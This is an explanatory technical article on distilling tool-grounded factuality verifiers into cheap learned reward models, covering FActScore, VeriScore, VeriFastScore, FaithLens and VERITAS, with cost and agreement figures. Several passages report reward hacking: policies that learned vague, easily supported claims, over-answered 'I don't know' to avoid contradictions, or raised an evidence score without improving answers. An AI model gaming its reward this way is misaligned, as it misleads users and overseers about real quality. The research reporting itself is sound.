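# Distilling tool-grounded verifiers into cheap learned reward models

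## What is a tool-grounded verifier, and what does it mean to distil one?

A tool-grounded verifier is a program that judges an AI model's output by checking it against an outside source, such as a web search, a document index, a simulator or the result of running code. It usually relies on a large language model to read this evidence and then give a verdict. Developers built such verifiers to measure how accurate a model's answers are. They now also use them in training, where the verdict serves as a reward and the model learns to produce more of the outputs that earn it.

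But checking is slow. A factual check of one long answer can take minutes, and training needs a verdict on every answer the model writes. One solution is to run the slow verifier on a limited set of outputs, train a faster model to predict its verdicts, and use the faster model's scores as the reward. This training is called distillation, the slow verifier is the teacher verifier, and the faster model is the distilled verifier.

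### The training loop

Reinforcement learning on language models repeats a cycle for each new prompt. The policy, which is the model being trained, generates several responses to the prompt. A scoring function assigns each response a number, called the reward. An optimiser then changes the policy's weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable.

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response only with the others in its group. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the advantage of response i, meaning the size and direction of the push it receives, as

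A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four responses score 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the mean is 2/3. Training pushes the policy towards the first response and equally hard away from the last, while the two in the middle give no push. To limit how far the policy drifts from a reference model, training also penalises Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

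The optimiser uses only the rewards and has no separate access to the truth, so any mistake in the scoring function enters the training signal. This is manageable in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare an answer with the solution or run the code. Long factual answers have no such check (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*), so the scoring function has to look things up.

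### One response through a factuality verifier

In an invented example, the prompt is "Tell me about Lake Baikal", and the policy answers: "Lake Baikal lies in southern Siberia. It is the deepest lake in the world, and its waters flow out through the Lena River." The last claim is false. The Lena rises close to the lake, but the lake drains through the Angara.

The verifier first splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that it can check one at a time. It replaces "it" and "its" with the name of the lake so that each claim works as a search query. It then searches for each claim, and a language model compares the claim with the results.

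| Atomic claim | What the search returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Baikal lies in southern Siberia. | Reference pages that place the lake there | Supported |
| Lake Baikal is the deepest lake in the world. | Pages that give its depth and rank | Supported |
| Lake Baikal's waters flow out through the Lena River. | Pages that name the Angara as the outlet | Unsupported |

Two claims out of three have support, so the simplest score is 2/3.

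This procedure goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which defines an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information and scores a response by the share of its atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. It scores atomic facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the paper's data mixed supported and unsupported information. In ChatGPT's biographies of 183 people, human annotators found support in Wikipedia for 58.3% of the atomic facts. The score depends on the source, and support in Wikipedia doesn't guarantee that a fact is true, but a program can check for it.

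FActScore measures precision only, and a policy can raise its precision by writing less. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and introduced a score that also counts how much the response covers. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, kept both features. Their score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, where

P = supported claims / all claims, and R = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

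K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, and VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims that models produce in that domain. If K is 4, the Baikal answer has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of about 0.57. An answer consisting only of "Lake Baikal lies in southern Siberia" would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/4, and so an F1 of 0.40. This one-sentence answer therefore ranks above the original under FActScore but below it under F1@K.

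VeriScore mainly criticises FActScore and SAFE for the claims they extract. Both extract everything, including opinions, examples and trivia; one of SAFE's claims was "3.2 is a number". SAFE also rewrites vague claims and filters out irrelevant ones, but Song and colleagues found that the filter removed some claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, those that describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Its extraction model sees the neighbouring sentences, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

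VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if search results contradict it or if they don't settle it either way. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. A claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era gets the same verdict as the false claim about the Lena, simply because no search snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and pre-Meiji Japan together. A reward model that learns from such verdicts will mark down claims that are hard to look up as well as claims that are wrong.

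The verifier from Chen, Asai and colleagues compares the whole response with retrieved documents, without first splitting it into claims. It returns 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. It would give the Baikal answer 0 for its one error, but would not penalize the stuffed tigers.

The source of evidence can also vary. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims correlated with the original's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. The extract, search and judge pipeline is still used with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its primary metric, with GPT-5 performing the language-model steps.

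### Why a judge needs outside evidence

A strong language model can also judge a response from memory, which is far simpler than checking it with tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C), where the verdict ŷ depends only on the output x and any context C supplied with it. If neither contains the deciding fact, the judge falls back on its priors. The missing fact may be the state of the world after an action, such as the contents of a file that a software agent claims to have edited, or a piece of knowledge, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

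Min and colleagues measured how inaccurate a judge can be without evidence. They had ChatGPT rate the atomic facts in biographies written by three systems, once from memory and once with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The third system, PerplexityAI, uses a search engine to write its answers.

| Author of the biographies | Human annotators | ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT from memory |
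|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 82.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 90.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% | 74.8% |

*Share of atomic facts that each judge rated as supported.*

When ChatGPT checked the facts in biographies it had written, relying only on memory, it accepted nine in ten, while annotators could find support for fewer than six in ten. It also ranked the most accurate of the three systems last. When it was given passages to check the facts against, the share it accepted came within seven percentage points of the annotators' figure, and it ranked the systems correctly.

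A natural explanation is that the judge accepted the false statements because the same weights had produced them. The data fit this but do not prove it. A smaller judge built on LLaMA, a different model family, also gave PerplexityAI the lowest marks when judging from memory, so something about PerplexityAI's claims, perhaps their obscurity, must explain part of the pattern.

Polling several language-model judges helps less than one would hope, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is larger among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, those ten carry about as much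 information as 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5).

Training can reinforce a shared error. In the earlier group of four responses, with scores of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, suppose the Baikal answer is one of the two that scored 2/3. Its advantage is zero because its score equals the group's mean. If a judge without evidence accepts the Lena claim, the answer's score rises to 1 and the group's mean rises to 3/4. The advantage is then positive, so the optimiser makes the false claim more likely.

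It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short questions or say "I don't know". The grader's knowledge of individual facts hardly carried over to new questions, where it corrected about one answer in a hundred. On that evidence, a better-informed verifier teaches the policy few facts.

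Students did pick up a judge's systematic errors about a whole kind of question. At its default threshold, a judge without reference answers accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer everything. When Yue and Vance tightened the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, it rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, one student refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known before. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, because the judges had the same weakness. The same judge with the reference answer in its prompt needed no stricter threshold, and its students refused none of these questions. The answers and training runs were short, so the result may not carry over to long responses with dozens of claims. But it suggests that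 outside evidence helps mainly by removing errors that run through an entire category.

Evidence doesn't always help, either. When You and colleagues compared five judges that run such explicit checks on three benchmarks, the gains over ordinary judges were uneven, though those benchmarks mostly measure preferences and leave little to look up. Irrelevant evidence can also do harm. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), two models answered questions worse with an irrelevant document in the prompt than with no document. The experiment did not test verifiers, but a verifier that retrieves the wrong page runs a similar risk.

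### Distilling the verifier

Distillation, in the sense used here, has a fixed order of work:

1. Collect outputs from the policy or from similar models.
2. Run the teacher verifier on them, tools included, and store its verdicts.
3. Train a cheaper model to predict those verdicts.
4. Use the cheaper model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Distillation more often refers to copying a policy, where a small model learns to write what a large one writes. A distilled verifier instead learns to grade answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of distillation in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Some of their runs start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled policy, and the reward in those runs comes partly from a small "truthfulness reward model" that they trained on the verdicts of a verifier with access to Wikipedia.

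The idea of replacing an expensive judge with a learned one is older than tool-grounded verifiers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing agents on human judgement, and called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive". They showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and recorded which clip each person preferred. They then fitted a reward model r̂ so that

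P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

where R1 and R2 are the sums of r̂ over each clip. The agent trained on r̂, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. Reward models for chatbots follow the same scheme, with people as the expensive teacher.

An important difference between the two cases is how much of the teacher's information the learned model receives. The people in Christiano and colleagues' experiments judged a clip by watching it, and the reward model received much the same information. A teacher verifier judges using search results that its student may never receive.

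Distilled verifiers fall into two types, depending on whether they see the tool's results when they score. An evidence-reading verifier still receives outside text. It still needs the search, so the saving comes from replacing many calls to large models with fewer calls to a small one. Song and colleagues took a step in this direction by fine-tuning an open 8-billion-parameter model on GPT-4o's verdicts, with the search results included in each training example. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) went further by training one model to extract and judge all the claims in a response in a single pass over the search results.

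An evidence-free verifier, such as Li and colleagues' reward model, scores claims without searching for evidence. To prepare the reward model's training data, a verifier compared each claim with ten retrieved Wikipedia documents. During reinforcement learning, the reward model receives only the claim and returns a number between 0 and 1.

For the Baikal answer, an evidence-reading verifier has a page in its prompt that names the Angara, so it only has to detect the conflict. An evidence-free verifier has only the sentence about the Lena and its own weights, so it can catch the error only if its training left some trace of the right answer there. Otherwise it is in the same position as ChatGPT judging its own biographies from memory. Li and colleagues concede that a reward tied to the base model's existing knowledge could reinforce that model's mistakes, and they count on the Wikipedia-checked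 labels to correct for this. The labels do carry outside information into the reward model, but only about claims that someone checked in advance, while the policy keeps producing new ones. It is therefore an empirical question how much of the teacher's protection against shared errors remains without the tool, and the answer determines whether distillation is worthwhile.

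## What does it cost to check every training sample with tools?

VeriScore makes about sixty calls to language models and a search engine to score an average response, according to a count by Rajendhran and colleagues. Such a response has 14 sentences and yields 23 checkable claims.

| Step | Calls for one response |
|---|---|
| Extract the claims | 14 language-model calls, one per sentence |
| Look for evidence | 23 Google searches, one per claim |
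| Judge the claims | 23 language-model calls, one per claim |

This takes roughly 100 seconds, about 21 for the searches and 83 for the language models. The search fees come to less than two cents at $0.75 per thousand queries, the price Rajendhran and colleagues used in 2025.

VeriScore's speed is tolerable for evaluation, where a benchmark of 250 answers takes about seven hours to score. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores. In Li and colleagues' main setup, the policy goes through 13,230 prompts twice and writes eight answers per prompt each time, for a total of about 212,000 answers. Scoring them one after another with VeriScore would take 245 days and nearly five million searches.

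### Waiting time and expense

Most of those 245 days would be spent waiting, which is the easier problem to fix. The original VeriScore program makes its calls largely one at a time, even though most of them don't depend on one another. For instance, the search about Lake Baikal's depth doesn't need the result of the search about its outlet.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewrote the program for use during training. Their version sends the extraction requests for all sentences to a pool of language-model servers in one batch, and later does the same with the requests for verdicts. It also starts each Google search without waiting for the previous one to return. The average time per check fell from two minutes to under five seconds.

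That was fast enough to use the verifier itself as a reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues combined its precision score with bonuses for detail and relevance. Across six benchmarks, training cut the share of false claims by 23.1 percentage points on average and increased the number of correct facts in the answers by 23%. So a team with enough hardware can train against a tool-grounded verifier without distilling it.

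Batching doesn't reduce the number of calls, so hardware is still a limitation. Li and colleagues timed FActScore, VeriScore and their own distilled reward on the same 50 responses, using models of the same size on two Nvidia H100 GPUs. They ran each method once with sequential calls and once with up to 100 calls at the same time.

| Reward | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written |
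|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 s | 10.6 s | 52 | 56,700 | 5,900 |
| VeriScore | 235 s | 10.9 s | 33 | 334,000 | 3,400 |
| Distilled reward | 57 s | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,450 | 850 |

*Averages per response. The counts come from the parallel runs.*

Running VeriScore in parallel made it about 21 times faster but changed the number of input tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) by less than 1%. Much of this input is repetitive. The extraction model receives the whole response again for every sentence, and the judging model receives a new set of search results for every claim.

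Suppose a language-model provider charges $0.30 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and searches cost $0.75 per thousand. VeriScore then costs about ten cents per response for language-model calls, plus two and a half cents for its 33 searches. The distilled reward costs about a tenth of a cent per response.

Search prices vary even more widely. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a price of $35 per thousand requests for web search through Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47 times the figure above. At that rate, the same 33 searches would cost $1.14, making search by far the largest expense.

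### What distillation has saved so far

Li and colleagues' reward combines a checklist of facts verified in advance with their small truthfulness model, and neither part needs a search during training. Computing the reward takes 127 seconds per training step, against 1,056 seconds with FActScore, which is an 8.3-fold reduction. They report it as 5.4-fold, but that is the reduction for the whole step, which drops from 1,141 seconds to 212. The whole step also includes about 35 seconds to generate the answers and 50 seconds for everything else. Even after distillation, scoring takes more than half of the step.

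The method needs about 20 hours of preparation on four H100s to sample answers, verify their claims and train the models. Each training step is then 929 seconds shorter, so the elapsed time saved exceeds the preparation time after 78 steps. In GPU time, this takes only about 20 steps, because training uses 16 GPUs. A full run has around 410 steps, so the method saves time within the first run by either measure.

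The teacher verifier labelled about 693,000 claims for the 14-billion-parameter policy. FActScore would make that many searches in 26 training steps.

Li and colleagues also describe the prepared materials as permanently reusable, even for models of other sizes, but they collected separate labels and trained a separate truthfulness model for each of their three policy sizes. The checklists cover only the prompts they were built for. A team that changes its policy or its prompts will probably have to repeat at least part of the preparation.

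The saving is smaller when the distilled verifier still needs search results. The single-pass VeriFastScore searches once per sentence instead of once per claim, which reduces the average number of searches from 23 to 14 and the fee by 39%. Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold speedup over VeriScore, but their average times of 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore give a ratio of 4.5. The higher figure may be an average of the speedups on individual responses. Search takes up 59% of VeriFastScore's time, and a faster model would not shorten that part. Rajendhran and colleagues consider the method too slow for training that needs quick feedback, though they timed it without the batching that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used.

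Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, claim the largest saving. They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to retract or correct doubtful claims in its own answers. They scored each attempt with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They put the cost of computing these rewards over the first 300 training steps at $3,818, and estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much.

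Both figures are simple products:

- Gemini: 32,768 samples per step × 300 steps × $0.035 per search = $344,064
- Probes: 12.43 hours × 128 GPUs × $2.40 per GPU-hour = $3,818

The Gemini figure covers only search fees. It excludes Gemini's input and output tokens and assumes one search per sample, so it probably understates the grader's cost. The probe figure is also incomplete, because it covers only the time spent computing rewards. It excludes the cost of labeling the training examples with Gemini and training the probes on them.

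Another experiment in the paper gives a rough estimate of the labelling cost. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on all the training and validation data for the two reward probes. Two passes over the data took 2,756 steps of 128 examples each, which implies about 176,000 labelled examples. If each label took one search at $0.035, the labels cost about $6,200, more than the probes cost to run. Including this cost lowers the ratio from 90 to about 34. Adding the cost of labels for two further probes, which find the doubtful claims, would lower it further.

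The price of search matters even more. At $0.75 per thousand, the 9.8 million searches would cost about $7,400, roughly twice the GPU cost of the probes. Neither estimate includes the cost of the language model that would have to read the results. Distillation would probably still be cheaper, but most of the ninetyfold saving comes from one provider's search fee.

### When distillation pays for itself

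A short formula shows how many samples a training run must score before distillation saves money. Let

- M be the number of responses that the teacher verifier labels,
- cT be the teacher's cost per response,
- cS be the distilled verifier's cost per response,
- Ctrain be the cost of training the distilled verifier, and
- N be the number of responses scored during reinforcement learning.

Using the teacher throughout costs N·cT. Distilling it first costs M·cT + Ctrain + N·cS. The two are equal when

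N = (M·cT + Ctrain) / (cT − cS)

We assume M = 20,000 labels, cT = $0.10, cS = $0.001 and Ctrain = $500. The measurements above make these prices plausible. The two costs per response are close to the language-model costs of VeriScore and of Li and colleagues' reward at the token prices assumed earlier. Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned VeriFastScore on four A100 GPUs for one to two days, which would cost between $230 and $460 at $2.40 per GPU-hour. They used about 8,900 labelled responses, so 20,000 is generous.

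The labels then cost $2,000, which brings the total investment to $2,500. At a saving of $0.099 per response, the break-even point is about 25,250 responses. Li and colleagues' policy generates 512 responses per step, so it would break even after 50 steps. Over the full run of 212,000 responses, the teacher would cost about $21,200 and the distilled verifier about $2,700, including preparation. Prasad and colleagues score 32,768 samples in a single step, so a run on their scale would break even within the first step.

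Most of the upfront cost is for labels. When cS is close to zero, the formula reduces to roughly M + Ctrain/cT, or 25,000 here, so distillation starts to save money once training has scored somewhat more responses than the teacher labelled. This also limits how often a team can retrain the verifier and still save money. If the policy changes so much that the verifier needs 20,000 new labels and a new round of training, the team has to score another 25,250 responses to recover the cost, so retraining after every 25,000 responses would save nothing.

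A verifier that reads evidence still incurs search costs. With 14 searches at $0.75 per thousand, cS rises to about $0.012. The break-even point barely changes, to 28,400 responses, but the cost of the full run nearly doubles, to about $5,000.

The formula compares only prices, with no adjustment for any difference in quality between the distilled verifier's scores and the teacher's. If the policy learns new errors from the cheaper scores, the money saved is a poor measure of the result.

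### Cheaper checks that keep the evidence

Before replacing the teacher, a team can make it cheaper, for example by searching a local document index instead of the web, which removes the fee per query and the provider's rate limits. Li and colleagues labelled their training data this way, with a local copy of Wikipedia. Their FActScore reward relied on an outside search service, so some of its 1,056 seconds per step was probably avoidable. Wikipedia covers less than the web, but the loss may be modest, since *FactAlign*'s Wikipedia-based counts closely tracked the Google-based ones.

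Chen, Asai and colleagues go further with their binary reward for contradiction-free responses, which reduces the work in two places. The first is search, which they finish before training begins. For each prompt, they query Google with a reference answer and store up to ten of the pages it returns. They then check every response to that prompt against the same pages, so the number of searches no longer grows with the number of responses or claims.

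The second saving comes from judging the whole response in one call. A program picks the eight most relevant passages, each up to 512 tokens long, from the stored pages, and a 32-billion-parameter model compares them with the response. The model therefore reads at most about 4,100 tokens of evidence per response. The version of VeriScore in the same study retrieves four 256-token passages for every claim, or about 23,600 tokens for a response with 23 claims. Dropping the claim-by-claim procedure made scoring two to four times faster, depending on the length of the response.

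The cheaper check also trained a better policy. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

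The policy trained on VeriScore got worse on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the policy had learned to write vague statements that were easy to support. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report no loss of general quality with their own VeriScore reward, possibly because it also rewards detail and answers that are better than a reference answer. So the comparison is better evidence against using VeriScore alone than against claim-by-claim checking in general.

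The policy trained on the binary reward mostly dropped claims that were wrong. In its biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions it often said "I don't know", which earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing. It declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. When it did answer, it was right 40% of the time, up from 22%.

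The method can miss errors because its stored pages cover what the reference answer covered, while the policy may write about something else. If the reference answer about Lake Baikal dealt only with its depth and wildlife, the pages might not mention the outlet. The false claim about the Lena would then contradict none of them and earn the full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues accept this risk and expect the stored pages to expose most errors. They also discard prompts for which they find fewer than three pages, which removes the obscure topics where a policy is probably most likely to invent things.

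A reward for avoiding contradictions also favours saying little. In one experiment, Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty on drifting from the original model to 0.001, and the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this.

Even so, a check this cheap weakens the financial case for distillation. If it costs half a cent per response and the other assumptions hold, the break-even point rises from 25,250 responses to 150,000. A run the size of Li and colleagues' would still exceed that, but distillation would save only about $250 in total and would give up the evidence.

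A simpler check would also drop the judging model. A program could count how often the names in a claim appear together in a large collection of text and treat a very low count as a warning. This still uses an outside source and needs only a lookup, but the count doesn't show how the names are related. Many texts mention both Lake Baikal and the nearby Lena, so the false claim about the outlet would probably pass.

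## How does a distilled verifier work if it still reads evidence?

Rajendhran and colleagues distilled VeriScore into VeriFastScore, a verifier that reads evidence. VeriFastScore is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

### One pass over the search results

VeriScore extracts claims before it searches, because a self-contained claim makes a good query. VeriFastScore extracts and judges claims in a single pass, so it has to search before it has any claims, and it uses the sentences of the response as queries instead. The second sentence of the Lake Baikal answer is "It is the deepest lake in the world, and its waters flow out through the Lena River." This query doesn't name the lake, so Google may return pages about the Lena that never mention Baikal's outlet.

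VeriFastScore makes up for vaguer queries by pooling the results:

1. It sends each sentence to Google and keeps the top ten results.
2. It joins the snippets, the short extracts shown with each result, into one block. An average response comes with about 186 snippets, or just over 4,000 tokens.
3. It puts the instructions, the whole response and the snippets into one prompt.
4. The model writes a list of all the checkable claims in the response and labels each one "Supported" or "Unsupported".
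5. A program calculates the score from the labels.

Because the model sees all the snippets at once, it can use a page retrieved by searching for one sentence to determine whether a claim in another is true. For example, a search for "Lake Baikal lies in southern Siberia" may well return a page that also names the Angara as the lake's outlet.

Searching by sentence still turns up rather different evidence from searching by claim. Only 17% of the pages VeriScore found by searching for claims also appeared in the sentence searches, though for about 60% of claims the two searches had at least one page in common.

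### Learning from VeriScore's verdicts

Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on 8,942 responses. They took nearly half from the data used in VeriScore's human evaluation and generated the rest with five language models, using prompts likely to produce factual answers. They ran VeriScore on every response and trained the small model to output the same list of claims and verdicts.

Training had two stages. In the first, the prompt contained the search results that VeriScore had used, so the labels fitted the evidence. The resulting model agreed with VeriScore on 63% of claims when it had results from claim searches, but on only 51% when it had results from sentence searches, which is what it would have in practice. The second stage therefore continued training on a 60:40 mixture of the two kinds of results, which raised agreement from 51% to 66% when the model had sentence-search results.

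This mixture may teach the model to accept claims that merely sound right, which the evidence is supposed to prevent. VeriScore's verdicts always came from the claim searches, so some second-stage examples probably label a claim "Supported" even though the prompt lacks the page that supported it. The overlap in pages doesn't show how common these examples are, since different pages can state the same fact.

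The labels also contain plain mistakes. One example of the training format, about Magna Carta, marks the claim that the charter's legacy inspires efforts towards justice as supported, but marks the same claim about freedom as unsupported. It also rejects the claim that the charter dates from the summer of 1215, even though several snippets beside it give the date as June 1215. A model that copies its teacher faithfully will learn these errors too.

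### How closely it agrees with VeriScore

| Evidence in the prompt | Same verdict | Different verdict | Claim missed | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From claim searches | 71.6% | 15.5% | 12.3% | 0.87 |
| From sentence searches | 66.0% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 0.80 |

*Percentages of the claims that VeriScore extracted. The second row covers only the newly generated responses.*

Fine-tuning matters more here than model size. GPT-4o, given the same task and three worked examples, reached a correlation of only 0.33 with sentence searches, and it found no claims in about 29% of responses.

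The correlation of 0.80 makes the agreement on individual claims look better than it is, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out when a program adds up the claims in a response. Where both verifiers found a claim in the sentence-search test, they gave the same verdict 79% of the time (66 / 83.6). VeriScore accepted 59% of the claims in that test, so a model that accepted every claim would agree with it roughly 59% of the time.

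The two verifiers agree more closely when their scores are averaged over many responses, because more of the errors cancel. When Rajendhran and colleagues used both verifiers to score twelve language models on 100 prompts, the models' average scores correlated at 0.94. That is high enough to rank models roughly, but reinforcement learning requires finer distinctions. GRPO compares several answers from one policy to the same prompt, and those answers may differ by only a claim or two. The 0.80 correlation was measured across different models and prompts, where the differences are larger, so the correlation within a GRPO group could be considerably lower.

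Some of the disagreement with VeriScore may not come from VeriFastScore's errors. The paper's first author checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand against the evidence in its prompt and found the wrong verdict on 8.5% of them. This is much lower than the 21% disagreement, perhaps because VeriScore had other search results or was itself wrong. But the check covered only 21 responses and had a single reviewer.

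The direction of the errors is more worrying for a reward model. In about three quarters of them, VeriFastScore wrongly marked a claim as supported, often because a snippet covered the same topic or mentioned the same names. A snippet saying that the Lena rises near Lake Baikal could lead it to accept the false claim about the outlet, and the policy would then earn credit for that claim. VeriFastScore also missed claims in about six of the 21 responses. In half of those cases it listed claims only from the last few sentences, so the reward would not have penalized an error near the beginning.

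Rajendhran and colleagues also tried replacing the list of claims with a single score, produced by a small output layer that reads the response and the evidence. This would have suited reinforcement learning better because writing the list takes time. The layer's accuracy was 75% on the training data but only 45% on the test data, and they abandoned it. One likely reason for the gap is that a single score carries much less information than a list of verdicts. The same training set contains about 9,000 scores but over 160,000 labelled claims.

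### Search becomes the bottleneck

| Average seconds per response | Search | Language models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 21.4 | 83.0 | 104.4 |
| VeriFastScore | 13.5 | 9.5 | 23.0 |
| Speedup | 1.6× | 8.7× | 4.5× |

The speedups in the last row are calculated from the average times. As with the total, Rajendhran and colleagues report higher speedups for the two parts, 1.9 for search and 9.9 for the language models.

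Even a model that judged instantly would leave 13.5 seconds of searching, which limits the total speedup to 7.7.

Search also accounts for most of the cost when small models judge claims one at a time. These models decide whether a document supports a claim, so they could replace the judging model in VeriScore. One of them, MiniCheck, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 35,000 synthetic examples made with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that also explains its verdict. It costs about ten cents to run on 1,200 examples. At that rate, judging the 23 claims in a typical response costs a fifth of a cent, while 23 searches at $0.75 per thousand cost 1.7 cents, about nine times as much.

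FaithLens is also an exception to the rule that a student inherits its teacher's errors. Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, a large reasoning model, produce verdicts and explanations for claims in labeled public datasets. They discarded every example in which DeepSeek's verdict differed from the dataset's label. They also removed examples with unhelpful explanations and those that taught the model too little about other kinds of claim. After fine-tuning FaithLens on the remaining examples, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and explanations that led an untrained model to the correct verdict.

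| Model | Average score on 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 56.3 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 |
| FaithLens without the filtering | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (the teacher) | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 |

*Macro-F1, which averages the F1 for supported and unsupported claims.*

FaithLens slightly outperforms its teacher, and the results without filtering suggest that the independent labels are a large part of the reason. VeriFastScore had no independent labels to check against, because VeriScore's verdicts were the only labels available for its training responses.

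These scores measure only judging, because the benchmarks supply the document. The correct verdict is whatever follows from that document, even if the document is wrong. A team that uses FaithLens as a reward still has to find a suitable document for every claim.

### Reusing the policy's own search results

A verifier can avoid new searches when the policy has already done some. Search agents are language models that query a search engine, read the results and reason about them before they answer, so a record of their work already contains evidence.

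Developers often train such agents only on whether the final answer is right, which doesn't directly penalize them for ignoring the evidence they retrieve. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. It retrieved a page naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of a banker, then concluded there was no information about her husband.

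Their method, VERITAS, adds a reward for using the evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large model from Anthropic, labelled 27,000 pairs of search results and the reasoning that followed, giving a 1 if the reasoning took the results into account and a 0 if it didn't. Zhou and colleagues used 24,000 of these labels to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and kept the rest for testing.

| Judge | Agreement with Claude 3.7's labels | Agreement with a human |
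|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 75.3% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run again | 92.0% | 85.0% |

Claude 3.7 doesn't always give the same label twice, so a model trained to copy it can agree with it at most about 92% of the time. The small model comes within about two points of that. It also matches a human's labels more often than Claude 3.7 does, but one of the paper's authors labelled only 100 examples for that comparison, too few to establish a real difference.

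The small model then served as a reward for a 7-billion-parameter search agent. The total reward was

R = E + 0.05 × F

where E is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and F is the small model's score for how well the agent used its evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on seven sets of questions:

| Reward during training | Correct answers | Evidence score |
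|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Both, from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Both, after one pass through the data | 44.7% | 69.7% |

When training included the evidence reward from the start, the agent got the highest evidence score but hardly improved its answers. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to raise its score without getting better at the task. Its answers were better when the reward was phased in after one pass through the data. Three more runs with different random seeds scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the gain of about 1.5 points is probably real, though small.

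The evidence scores need more caution, because the distilled verifier that supplied the reward also did the scoring after training. A higher score may partly mean that the agent had learned to produce reasoning that this particular model scores highly. The criterion is also weak, because Claude's instructions required only that the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. An agent might meet it by repeating a few sentences from each page.

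This reward also doesn't check whether a page is right. An agent that faithfully follows a false page gets the full evidence score, and only the comparison with the reference answer can correct this. Because the policy chooses the queries, the verifier receives a contradicting page only if those queries retrieve it.

### Searching once per question

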